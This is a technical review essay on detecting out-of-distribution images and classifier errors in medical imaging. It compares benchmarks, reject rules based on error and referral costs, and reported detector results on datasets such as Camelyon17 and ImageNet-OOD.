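None of the schemes sorts images by whether they still contain the evidence. Cao and colleagues' "incorrectly prepared" set for eye photographs consists of poor-quality images and outliers, some of which may well be unreadable. But their set for chest X-rays consists of side views, images taken from front to back instead of back to front, and images of children, all of which a radiologist can read. In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on the side views and counted the frontal ones as incorrectly prepared.

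Many of their detectors handled these groups adequately. But no detector did significantly better than chance at flagging four held-out conditions, including collapsed lung and enlarged heart. A system using such a detector might reject a readable X-ray of a child and accept one showing a condition it had no label for.

Contextual shift also includes both images that lack evidence of the disease and images that may show it but that the model wasn't trained to read. A wrist X-ray of a patient with pneumonia contains no evidence of pneumonia, so more training wouldn't help. A chest CT often shows the lungs more clearly than an X-ray does, because it removes the overlap between structures, so the limitation is in the model. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as contextual shift can depend on the model, since they mention one trained to outline organs on both CT and MRI, for which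 neither type of scan is a contextual shift. However, an X-ray so overexposed that the lungs are invisible still falls in their covariate group, alongside images they want models to handle.

Lotfi and colleagues' simulated faults include downsampling, which discards detail, and gamma changes, which brighten or darken an image along a smooth curve. Software can undo a gamma change apart from rounding errors, as with the darker X-ray in the example above. Their detector is meant to flag both faults, along with 60 tumour scans from sub-Saharan Africa that they selected for differences in age, image quality and disease presentation. The tumours in these scans may be clearly visible, and a hospital there would get little use from a model that rejected such scans. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues more generally that risks and suitable remedies differ even within one type of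 shift.

### What training on the artefacts can recover

Researchers who favour robustness can reply that ink is an ordinary part of dermatology and a model should learn to handle it. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) work through this case in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. The disease changes how the skin looks in the image, and this signal should hold at any clinic. Clinicians also mark areas that look suspicious, but marking habits differ between clinics. A model trained at one clinic may learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer, then fail at another where doctors mark more or fewer lesions.

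Butler and colleagues suggest removing the marks from the images, or training on several clinics with different habits so that the model learns to ignore them. They ask whether enough signal remains once the model stops using the marks, and think the approach is feasible because suitable multi-site datasets exist. Their case study is a design exercise that shows how one might move the boundary, but it reports no new accuracy figures to measure the effect.

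Removing the marks works only if they don't cover anything important. Software that fills in the inked area produces just one of the possible clean images that match the visible skin. If the whole edge of a lesion is hidden, the software might draw a smooth edge or an irregular one, and the classifier would then assign 90% probability to a diagnosis based on generated skin. A detector that examined only the cleaned image might find nothing unusual.

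Training on inked images is safer. Where the lesion is still readable, the classifier can learn to ignore the ink. Where the edge is hidden, it should learn to give a probability near 50%, and the clinic can refer the image because of its low confidence, without a separate ink detector. The detector is most useful before this training, when the classifier may be confident without good reason. Adding some inked photographs to the training set, much as Koh and colleagues moved a slide into the Camelyon17 training set, would show how much of the 20-point drop with purple ink comes from unfamiliarity. If accuracy on the other inked photographs recovered, that would show the ink had not hidden the evidence.

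People can presumably read most of these photographs, since a doctor who marks a lesion usually wants a colleague to look at it. This supports referring the photographs to a person for now, but it also weakens the claim that the model should never generalise to them. If a dermatologist can make the diagnosis from the inked photograph alone, it contains the evidence, and a better model could in principle use it. If not, referral achieves little unless the reviewer has other information about the patient. The clinic should then clean the skin and take another picture.

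## Rejecting what the model gets wrong

Full-spectrum benchmarks require a detector to keep every image of a known disease from another hospital, while OpenMIBOOD requires it to flag them all. A classifier usually gets some of these images right and others wrong, so Averly and Chao want the detector to flag only the ones the classifier gets wrong. Under this rule, the detector may have to keep one X-ray and flag another even when both come from the same machine in Boston, or both from the hospital that trained the model.

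### A definition that depends on the model

Let $f$ be the deployed classifier and $y$ an image's true class, which may be one that the classifier has no label for. Averly and Chao give each image a target $z$:

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

An image of an unknown class always gets $-1$. An image of a known class can get either value, whether or not its appearance has changed. Keeping all covariate-shifted images is the special case where the classifier makes no mistakes on known classes, and flagging all of them is the special case where it is right on every familiar image and wrong on every shifted one.

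Averly and Chao test real classifiers on ImageNet and several shifted versions of it. The table shows their results on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The last column gives the share of renditions that MSP accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images.

| Classifier | Renditions classified correctly | Renditions accepted by MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 36.2% | 71.6% |
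| ResNet-50, CLIP | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Rejecting every rendition would discard correct answers for 36% to 88% of them, depending on the classifier. As accuracy rises, MSP accepts more renditions, which a benchmark that rewards flagging them would score as worse performance. With the weakest classifier, MSP still accepts too many. It accepts 71.6% of the renditions, but only 36.2% of all renditions are classified correctly, so at least 49% of the predictions it accepts are wrong. With the strongest classifier, at least 9% are wrong.

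Averly and Chao found that MSP was the best of five detectors at catching errors on ordinary ImageNet images across all their classifiers. It was generally the best on shifted images too, but no single detector was the best on unknown classes.

They also report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the better a detector can separate its correct predictions from its errors. Their measure, the F1 score for picking out correct predictions, exaggerates this effect because it rises with the classifier's accuracy even for a useless detector that accepts everything. Such a detector has a precision equal to the accuracy $a$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is $2a/(1+a)$. With the accuracies in the table, it would score 53% for the weakest classifier and 93% for the strongest.

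Under this definition, "out-of-distribution" no longer describes where an image comes from, since the detector should also flag X-rays from the model's own hospital that the model misreads, so "failure detection" is a better name. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls the same task "out-of-model-scope" detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right.

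### What a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a detector would catch if it always told shifted images from familiar ones. They simulated this detector using their knowledge of which images were shifted. They tested it on two networks and 27 test sets, which covered unknown classes, changes such as blur and brightness, and adversarial examples. Even with unknown classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the networks also misclassified familiar images. The detector caught fewer errors under the other two kinds of shift, and it rejected many correct predictions.

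One of their examples shows why. A network classifies 93.7% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Given 1,000 photographs of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened ones. A perfect detector of brightening would flag all 1,000 brightened photographs, which would catch 76% of all the errors but also discard 804 correct predictions.

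They also compared six real detectors, including MSP, and the ranking for recognising shifted images differed from the ranking for finding errors. ReAct, which clips unusually large values in the network's last layer, improved on plain MSP most clearly when the target was errors. However, the comparison used the correct answers to set each threshold, which a hospital could not do.

### When a referral is worth its cost

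No detector can identify wrong predictions with certainty, so a hospital has to decide how likely an error must be before it refers an image. The standard rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rejection rule and the resulting relation between error rate and rejection rate.

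The referral rule already applied to Camelyon17 and to inked photographs is a case of Chow's. If $C_e$ is the cost of an error, $C_r$ the cost of a referral, and $p(x)$ the probability that the model's prediction for image $x$ is wrong, the hospital should refer the image when

$$p(x) > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If the classifier's probabilities are correct, $p(x)$ is one minus the highest class probability, and the rule amounts to a threshold on MSP. When an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the hospital should refer every image on which the classifier is less than 90% confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on.

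Suppose a new hospital sends 1,000 images and the model misclassifies 150 of them. Suppose also that each error adds 10 to the total loss, each referral adds 1, and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Policy | Referrals | Errors remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refer 300 images that contain 110 of the errors | 300 | 40 | 700 |
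| Refer only the 150 errors | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Rejecting every image from the hospital is better than accepting them all only if the error rate exceeds 10%. Here it is 15%, so a blanket rejection is better than using no detector. Selective referral is better still because it separates 300 images with an error rate of 37%, which are worth referring, from 700 with an error rate of about 6%, which are worth accepting. To beat a blanket rejection with 300 referrals, a detector must catch more than 80 of the 150 errors. Referring 300 images at random would catch about 45 and cost 1,350.

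The comparison also depends on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. If they get 5% of referred images wrong, the average loss per referral is 1.5, and rejecting every image from the hospital gives a total loss of 1,500, the same as accepting them all. The selective policy gives a loss of 850, or somewhat more if reviewers struggle with the same images as the model.

Medical errors are rarely equally serious. If a missed cancer has a loss of 50, a false alarm 5 and a referral 1, the hospital should refer a case predicted to be benign when the probability of cancer exceeds 2%, but refer one predicted to be malignant only when the probability of a benign lesion exceeds 20%. The loss from a referral can also vary, for instance between day and night, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which this loss depends on the input.

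### Does confidence find the errors at another hospital?

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complain, as Guérin and colleagues do, that researchers say they want to catch a classifier's failures but then test whether their detectors recognise another dataset. Jaeger and colleagues instead tested how well a range of detectors caught errors under many kinds of shift, including the shift to the fifth hospital in Camelyon17.

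Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, one removes the images with the lowest confidence first and averages the error rate of the remaining images over every possible cut-off. Unlike AUROC for errors, AURC takes the classifier's accuracy into account. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a detector called ConfidNet separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 88.9%. MSP reached 87.5% when averaged over 50 passes with parts of the network randomly switched off. But this averaging raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, so MSP had the lower AURC (6.7% against 7.3%) and would let fewer errors through.

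No published method beat the MSP baselines across the whole range of shifts. Methods from the OOD literature did best on unknown classes that look very different from the training data, but did worse than MSP on most covariate shifts. Earlier comparisons may also have understated MSP's performance, because storing numbers with the usual 32 bits rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1 and loses their order. For one network on CIFAR-10, this rounding lowered MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 94.9% to 85.9%.

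The next table shows results on Camelyon17, with the training hospitals before the slash and the fifth hospital after it. ViT is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network and score | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC, fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 94.0% / 73.9% | 89.2% / 71.2% | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, ConfidNet | 94.0% / 73.9% | 95.6% / 73.6% | 13.2% |
| ViT, MSP | 99.6% / 83.4% | 98.1% / 78.6% | 6.3% |
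| ViT, Mahalanobis | 99.6% / 83.4% | 77.9% / 68.2% | 9.5% |

With ResNet-50, a random ordering would give an AURC of about 26%, and a perfect one about 4%. MSP is roughly halfway between the two, so its confidence is useful at the new hospital but much less reliable than at the old ones. ConfidNet does slightly better, but results on this hospital vary so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

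In both results, the Mahalanobis detector is worse than MSP at finding errors. But on OpenMIBOOD, a multi-layer version of it was the best at detecting slides from new scanners. A hospital that chose its detector by how well it recognises outside slides could therefore end up with one that is poor at finding the model's mistakes.

### Counting lost quality in segmentation

Much medical software segments scans, meaning it outlines structures on them, and an outline can be partly right. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023), the best detector missed an average of 31% of shifted scans when it kept 95% of familiar ones, and the team concluded that no method was acceptable. But some of the missed scans may have been segmented well. The team re-examined the same benchmark in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection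 on 3D Medical Images* (2023) and weighted each scan by how much segmentation quality dropped on it.

Quality here is the Dice score, which runs from 0, for an outline that does not overlap the expert's at all, to 1 for a perfect match. Let $S(x,y)$ be the score for scan $x$ with expert outline $y$, and $S_0$ the average on familiar scans. With the threshold set to keep 95% of familiar scans, the expected performance drop is

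$$\text{EPD} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted scans}}\left[(S_0 - S(x,y))\cdot \mathbb{1}[x \text{ accepted}]\right]$$

Suppose the model averages 0.8 on familiar scans and scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on three outside scans. Accepting all three gives an EPD of $(0 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3$, or about 0.27. Rejecting only the scan with a score of 0.2 lowers the EPD to about 0.07, but it stays at 0.27 if the only scan rejected is the one with a score of 0.8.

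The table shows results for two changes of scanner, one in outlining lung nodules on CT and one in outlining a tumour of the hearing and balance nerve on MRI. MOOD-1 is based on the winning entry in a 2022 competition, and the histogram detector is of the kind Frolova and colleagues described. Entropy measures how uncertain the segmentation network's predictions are.

| Detector | CT: AUROC | CT: EPD | MRI: AUROC | MRI: EPD |
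|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | – | 0.32 | – | 0.03 |
| MOOD-1 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Histogram | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The histogram detector recognises the new MRI scanner perfectly, but that scanner barely affects the segmentation. The new CT scanner makes the segmentation clearly worse, and MOOD-1 prevents more of that loss than any other detector, although its AUROC for recognising the scanner is close to chance. Anyone choosing a detector by AUROC would have picked the histogram for both scanners.

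EPD is also flawed because it doesn't penalize rejecting outside scans. A detector that rejects every scan from the new MRI machine gets a perfect-looking EPD of 0, compared with 0.03 for accepting them all. Yet it would send every one of those scans to a radiologist to avoid a tiny loss. The requirement to keep 95% of familiar scans does not prevent this. A fairer measure would add a penalty for each referral, as Chow's rule does.

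Vasiliuk and colleagues also retrained the CT network on scans with added noise, changed brightness, missing slices and flips. The original network made 1.53 more false detections per scan on shifted scans than on familiar ones. The retrained network, without rejecting any scans, made 7.04 fewer than the original made on familiar scans, which was better than any combination of network and detector. Robust training can therefore help more than out-of-distribution detection, and a score that measures only whether the detector recognised the shift would not show this. But a network that outlined nothing would make no false detections, so this result needs a matching count of missed nodules.

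### Objections

A new hospital doesn't know which images the model has misclassified until somebody labels them. Guérin and colleagues say that errors are easy to count because researchers have labelled datasets, but a department that has just installed the software doesn't have one. The detector can still run, because the hospital needs labels only to check it. A policy of accepting or rejecting all of the hospital's images needs the same check, because the right choice depends on the model's error rate there.

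A sample of labelled images is enough for that decision, but it can't be very small. If the model gets 15 of 100 images wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 8% to 22%, so it may or may not exceed 10%. With 60 errors in 400 images, the range narrows to about 11% to 19%. The hospital needs more labels to choose a confidence threshold, because it has to estimate the error rate at different levels of confidence.

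The images that should be rejected also change whenever the model does. Jaeger and colleagues trained the vision transformer for Camelyon17 in two ways, which differed in learning rate and in whether parts of the network were randomly switched off. Both versions were right on 99.6% of patches from the training hospitals, but at the fifth hospital the first was right on 83.4% and the second on 60.5%. A list of the first version's errors would miss more than half of the second's. Benchmark designers would like to label each image once, but the correct policy differs between the two versions. If an error is five times as bad as a referral, accepting all of the first version's predictions is better than rejecting them all, and the reverse is true for the second. The hospital can run each new model on the images it has already labelled.

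A more serious problem is that a correct prediction may be luck. When ink hides the whole edge of a skin lesion, the best possible classifier is right half the time. Averly and Chao's definition keeps the half of those photographs that it classifies correctly, but no detector could tell which half that is. Chow's rule handles this case better because it uses the probability of an error instead of the outcome. That probability is 50% for each of these photographs, so the rule refers them all. Outcomes are still useful for testing a detector, because over many images they show whether it gives low confidence to predictions that are often wrong.

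*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) relates the best rejection rule to the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If $\eta^*(x)$ is the true distribution over labels and $\eta(x)$ the model's, the model's expected cross-entropy, a standard training loss, is

$$H(\eta^*(x)) + \mathrm{KL}(\eta^*(x)\,\|\,\eta(x))$$

The first term corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, as with the hidden lesion, and the second to epistemic uncertainty, as with a readable image from an unfamiliar scanner. Either kind of uncertainty can justify a referral.

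Researchers working on aircraft that land by camera have tried looking inside the network to catch predictions that are correct only by luck. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) keeps Guérin and colleagues' idea of scope but requires predictions to be "acceptably accurate" rather than exactly correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its predictions have been shown to rely on. Otherwise, the system should discard the prediction, however high the network's confidence. In a chest X-ray model, this could catch a correct diagnosis that the network reached without responding to the lungs. Somebody would first have to establish which features are medically relevant, since the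 pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues studied could rely on signs of which hospital took the image.

The hardest objection to answer is that confidence itself can fail under shift. Averly and Chao's ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified every photograph in ImageNet-A, yet MSP accepted 81.5% of them. ImageNet-A is close to a worst case, because its creators selected photographs that classifiers get wrong. But the average gap between ResNet-50's confidence and its accuracy also grew on Camelyon17, from 1 percentage point at the training hospitals to 14 at the fifth hospital. Jaeger and colleagues also tested a method that sets a threshold to guarantee a maximum error rate. The guarantee held on familiar images but began to fail when they corrupted the images.

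*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If predictions made with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time at a new hospital, the rule in the example above still accepts them, although their error rate is twice the 10% limit.

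Defining the target as the model's errors does not solve this. Baek and colleagues point out that Averly and Chao's framework reveals the problems of existing detectors without providing a solution. A hospital can correct the probabilities once it has a labelled sample of its own images. Until then, it cannot tell whether to trust high confidence on those images, and referring all of them is the better choice if it expects an error rate above 10%.

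## ImageNet-OOD: what detectors respond to

Researchers proposed most detectors as ways to find new classes. A test on unknown classes is evidence that a detector does this only if the new images otherwise resemble the training images. Often they don't, which is why a detector using crude style statistics could solve the older digit benchmark almost perfectly. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) therefore collects images of new classes that otherwise look like ImageNet, and uses them to test what nine detectors respond to.

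### New classes that look familiar

ImageNet's thousand training classes come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories arranged in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The same procedure produced both, so a photograph from an unused category should differ from the training images mainly in what it shows. Test sets from other sources, such as wildlife photographs or close-ups of textures, differ in other ways too. Earlier test sets taken from ImageNet-21K avoided this problem but included known classes. ImageNet-O, for example, includes pastry dough as a new class although "dough" is a training class, so a detector that correctly accepts the picture is marked wrong.

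Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed every training class and everything above or below it in the tree. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it is above the training class "ice cream". They also removed the categories under "organism", where everyday and biological names overlap in ways the tree does not record, as with "herbivore" and "cattle". This left 5,074 categories. They then dropped categories that people cannot tell apart from a training class in a photograph, such as violas, which look like violins. Checking every category against all thousand training classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so they compared a category with a training class only when the two share a parent in the tree, which left 13,831 pairs.

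ImageNet-OOD also excludes categories that a network might reasonably treat as part of a class it knows. For example, a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat would then arguably be a known class with a new appearance, even though its label is new. The same problem arises if a chest X-ray model trained on "healthy" and "pneumonia" has learned to recognise any cloudy lung.

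ImageNet-OOD took about 26 hours of manual work and contains 31,807 images from 637 classes, mostly tools, household objects and food. Removing the ambiguous cases makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier than telling an unfamiliar disease from a familiar one that closely resembles it.

### The advantage over MSP disappears

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran the nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows AUROC averaged over the networks. OpenImage-O contains new classes from a different photograph collection, and the sketches show ImageNet's own classes. The last column shows AUROC for failure detection, where misclassified ImageNet photographs also count as images to flag. Max-Logit uses the classifier's largest raw output before the softmax, Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, and ASH-B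 simplifies the features before scoring them.

| Detector | ImageNet kept, OpenImage-O flagged | ImageNet kept, ImageNet-OOD flagged | Sketches kept, ImageNet-OOD flagged | Failure detection, ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
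| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD both advantages vanish, and the best detector, Max-Cosine, beats MSP by only 0.9 points. Among the images where they disagree most with MSP, ViM tends to flag those that look like textures, and ASH-B flags those that look like text. Much of their apparent ability to detect new classes seems to have come from recognising a different kind of picture.

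Even the small gains that remain are of doubtful use to a hospital. Like the pooled AUROC on DIGITS, the AUROC for detecting new classes is a weighted average, here of one score for correctly classified photographs and another for misclassified ones. Switching from MSP to Max-Logit lowers the first from 86.9% to 86.3% and raises the second from 54.7% to 61.8%. At 76% accuracy, about that of a standard ResNet-50, the weighted average rises from 79.2% to 80.4%. Max-Logit's overall gain therefore comes from giving more normal scores to photographs that the classifier gets wrong. This helps to separate new classes from known ones, since those photographs do show known classes, but it makes errors harder to catch, which is why MSP leads in the last column.

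Newer networks score much higher than the ones in this experiment. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, report an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD for the best of 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. But EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the supposedly new classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumps for networks with this kind of training, while their ordinary accuracy barely changes.

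Rozumnyi and colleagues also suspect that ImageNet-OOD still contains some covariate shift, because its images come from outside the thousand-class collection. They tested detectors on 655 ImageNet validation images that, on re-examination, showed none of the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". The best AUROC with EVA02-L falls to 84.2% on these images. This does not prove their suspicion, because images that once fooled human annotators are bound to be harder, and over half show a close relative of the originally labelled class.

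### Known things in an unfamiliar style

The nearest-neighbour score of 26.3% means that in about 74% of pairs, the detector rated a sketch of a class the network was trained on as more abnormal than a photograph of a class it wasn't. All nine detectors scored below 50% on sketches and on the cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R. A full-spectrum benchmark would count these scores as a serious failure.

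Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. The sketch results alone can't establish this, because a sketch changes an image's appearance drastically, while some of the new classes differ only modestly from known ones. A fair comparison needs shifts of equal size, and no natural unit measures both.

The researchers tried to compare renditions and new classes at equal distances from ImageNet. They used a separate network, trained without labels on another photograph collection, to measure the distance from each image to its nearest ImageNet neighbour. They then divided the renditions and the new classes into 100 subsets each by this distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC. For the energy score, the fitted AUROC at a distance of zero is about 86% for renditions and about 77% for new classes. ViM and ReAct also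 showed a clear difference, but MSP did not. I find this suggestive rather than decisive, because the values at zero are extrapolations and a different network might have measured the distances differently.

Detectors also respond to semantic shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes tests on subsets of ImageNet-21K graded by the size of their semantic and covariate shifts. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, and it was highest when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift small. The size of the semantic shift made little difference for two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat.

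Hospitals would benefit more from knowing whether detectors flag unfamiliar images that the classifier labels correctly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the new-class images and counted how many correct predictions the detector would also discard.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
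| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 83.1% | 92.3% |

Every detector discards correct answers much more often when the style changes. On ordinary photographs, ViM discards only slightly more of them than MSP, so a developer who tested only on familiar images would not notice the difference. If a detector behaved this way on X-rays, it would refer many images from another hospital that the model had classified correctly. The number would depend on how much the scanners differ, which is usually far less than a photograph differs from a cartoon.

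In one photograph of an ostrich, a simple zoom barely affects the classifier's prediction but makes some detectors rate the image as much less normal. Before the zoom, ResNet-50 classifies the image correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and all the detectors in the example rate it as more normal than 99% of the new-class images. After the zoom, ResNet-50 still classifies it correctly, with 98% confidence. MSP rates it as more normal than 95.3% of the new-class images, but the figure falls to 83.7% for the energy score and about 61% for ViM and ReAct. A single image can't show how often this happens, but the previous table suggests that it isn't rare.

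### Detection scores from untrained networks

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights to see how much of this sensitivity depends on what a network has learned. The detectors still flagged severely blurred photographs, with AUROCs above 50%. They scored severely noisy photographs, and usually renditions, as more normal than ordinary photographs. Their AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50%.

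Detectors such as Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour compare each image with the features of the training images. Those features provide a reference even if the network that computes them is random, just as a table of brightness counts does for the histogram detector on CT and MRI scans. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that an untrained network has no in-distribution, so a sound detector using one should perform at chance on everything, but this is too strong for these detectors. The experiment does show that an image's appearance can change its score even when the network has learned nothing about classes. The result near 50% is also good evidence that ImageNet-OOD resembles ImageNet in its simple visual statistics, as its designers intended.

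Existing detectors react to changes in appearance, but they may not reliably flag another hospital's images, because blur and noise moved the scores in opposite directions. A clinic that relied on such a score might get an alarm when a scan is blurred and an unusually reassuring score when it is noisy. Trained networks need not show this exact pattern, but their sensitivity also varies with the kind of shift. For example, ViM's AUROC for separating new classes from known ones is 31.8% with sketches and 46.4% with corrupted photographs.

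Networks trained on medical images may have the opposite problem and miss changes that are obvious to a person. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Let $x_d$ be the features that identify the domain, $x_y$ those that identify the class, and $z$ the network's internal representation. They model training as minimising

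$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards the network for discarding information about the image, and the second for keeping what predicts the label. If every training image is a colon slide, knowing that an image is a colon slide does not help predict its class. Provided that $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent, a network that compresses perfectly therefore ends up with $I(x_d;z)=0$, and a detector that sees only $z$ cannot recognise a foreign domain.

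Real networks do not compress perfectly, and Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure this quantity directly. In their results with a colon-tissue classifier, MSP had an FPR95 of 3.3% on chest X-rays but 96.1% on photographs of textures, slightly worse than the 95% expected from random guessing. ReAct's FPR95 on the chest X-rays was 41.0%. Their account may also help explain why most detectors in OpenMIBOOD barely detected the change to a new slide scanner when the classifier had been trained on images from only one scanner.

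Their remedy uses two detectors. The first looks for foreign images by measuring distances in the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a wide range of images, and the second uses the medical classifier's own features. For the nearest-neighbour detector with a ResNet-50 classifier, this raised average AUROC on foreign domains from 91.1% to 99.2% and hardly changed it on new classes from the same domain. They assume that a foreign image never has a known label, so the experiments do not test how the method would treat colon slides from another hospital.

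### Whether a network should signal harmless changes

Li and colleagues question whether anyone should use a classifier's outputs to detect covariate shift. Engineers design networks so that harmless changes to an image do not alter the predictions. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in an image, which helps a network recognise an object wherever it appears, and data augmentation trains it to give the same answer when colours or contrast change. Li and colleagues include images from different hospitals among the inputs that users may want a model to handle rather than flag.

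The conflict is easy to state formally. Let $T$ be a harmless change, such as a new contrast setting, and $f(x)$ the network's outputs. If training succeeds completely, then $f(T(x)) = f(x)$, and any score $s$ calculated from those outputs satisfies

$$s(f(T(x))) = s(f(x))$$

The detector gives both versions the same score, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 50%. A higher AUROC would mean that the network's outputs still depend on something the engineers wanted it to ignore.

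Li and colleagues present this as an argument about design and do not test it. It applies fully only to a perfectly invariant network, whereas correct classification requires only that the most probable class stay the same. The zoomed ostrich, for example, kept its label while its energy score changed. The argument also does not rule out reading the signal somewhere else. A histogram, an early layer or the scanner name stored with the file can reveal a new machine without making the diagnosis depend on it. I think this is a good argument against using one set of outputs for both jobs, but it does not show that a hospital must give up either goal.

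One experiment by Li and colleagues does show detection training harming robustness. They applied outlier exposure to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This method adds images of other classes to the training data and teaches the network to give every label equal probability on them. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by over 10%. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, so part of the damage was not specific to shift. A detector added after training would not have this effect, because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

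### Finding new classes is a separate difficulty

Li and colleagues are no more optimistic about detecting new classes with these methods. The methods can measure how unusual a classifier's features are or how uncertain its label is, but neither is the same as whether an image comes from a different distribution. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The training did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

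They also estimated how much of the problem a better score could solve. Using several networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to labelled features from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. An ordinary detector would not have labelled examples from both, but even with them the classifier could not separate the two datasets completely. Its error was over 5% even with the largest DINOv2 network. They call this error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it. In a related test, choosing the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and wildlife, so a developer could not choose them without knowing which kinds of images the detector will receive.

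Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, finds a similar gap between what can be learned from labelled examples and what detectors find without them, and describes the work as complementary to that of Li and colleagues. Balachandran also reports that one document detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because memos, the supposedly new class, were in its training data. The AUROC rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model. A score below chance can therefore come from a mistake in the benchmark as well as from a deliberate decision to count sketches as in-distribution.

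Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this depends on

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

so it requires some idea of what the outside images look like. The most direct approach is to train an extra class for "anything else", but its examples must resemble what arrives later. When Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, it recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice. Nobody can collect examples of every disease a model might meet. A manufacturer that wants an alarm for unfamiliar scanners is in a better position, because it can at least obtain images from several existing machines, though a future machine unlike any of them could still go unnoticed.

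## Training one model to generalise and to detect

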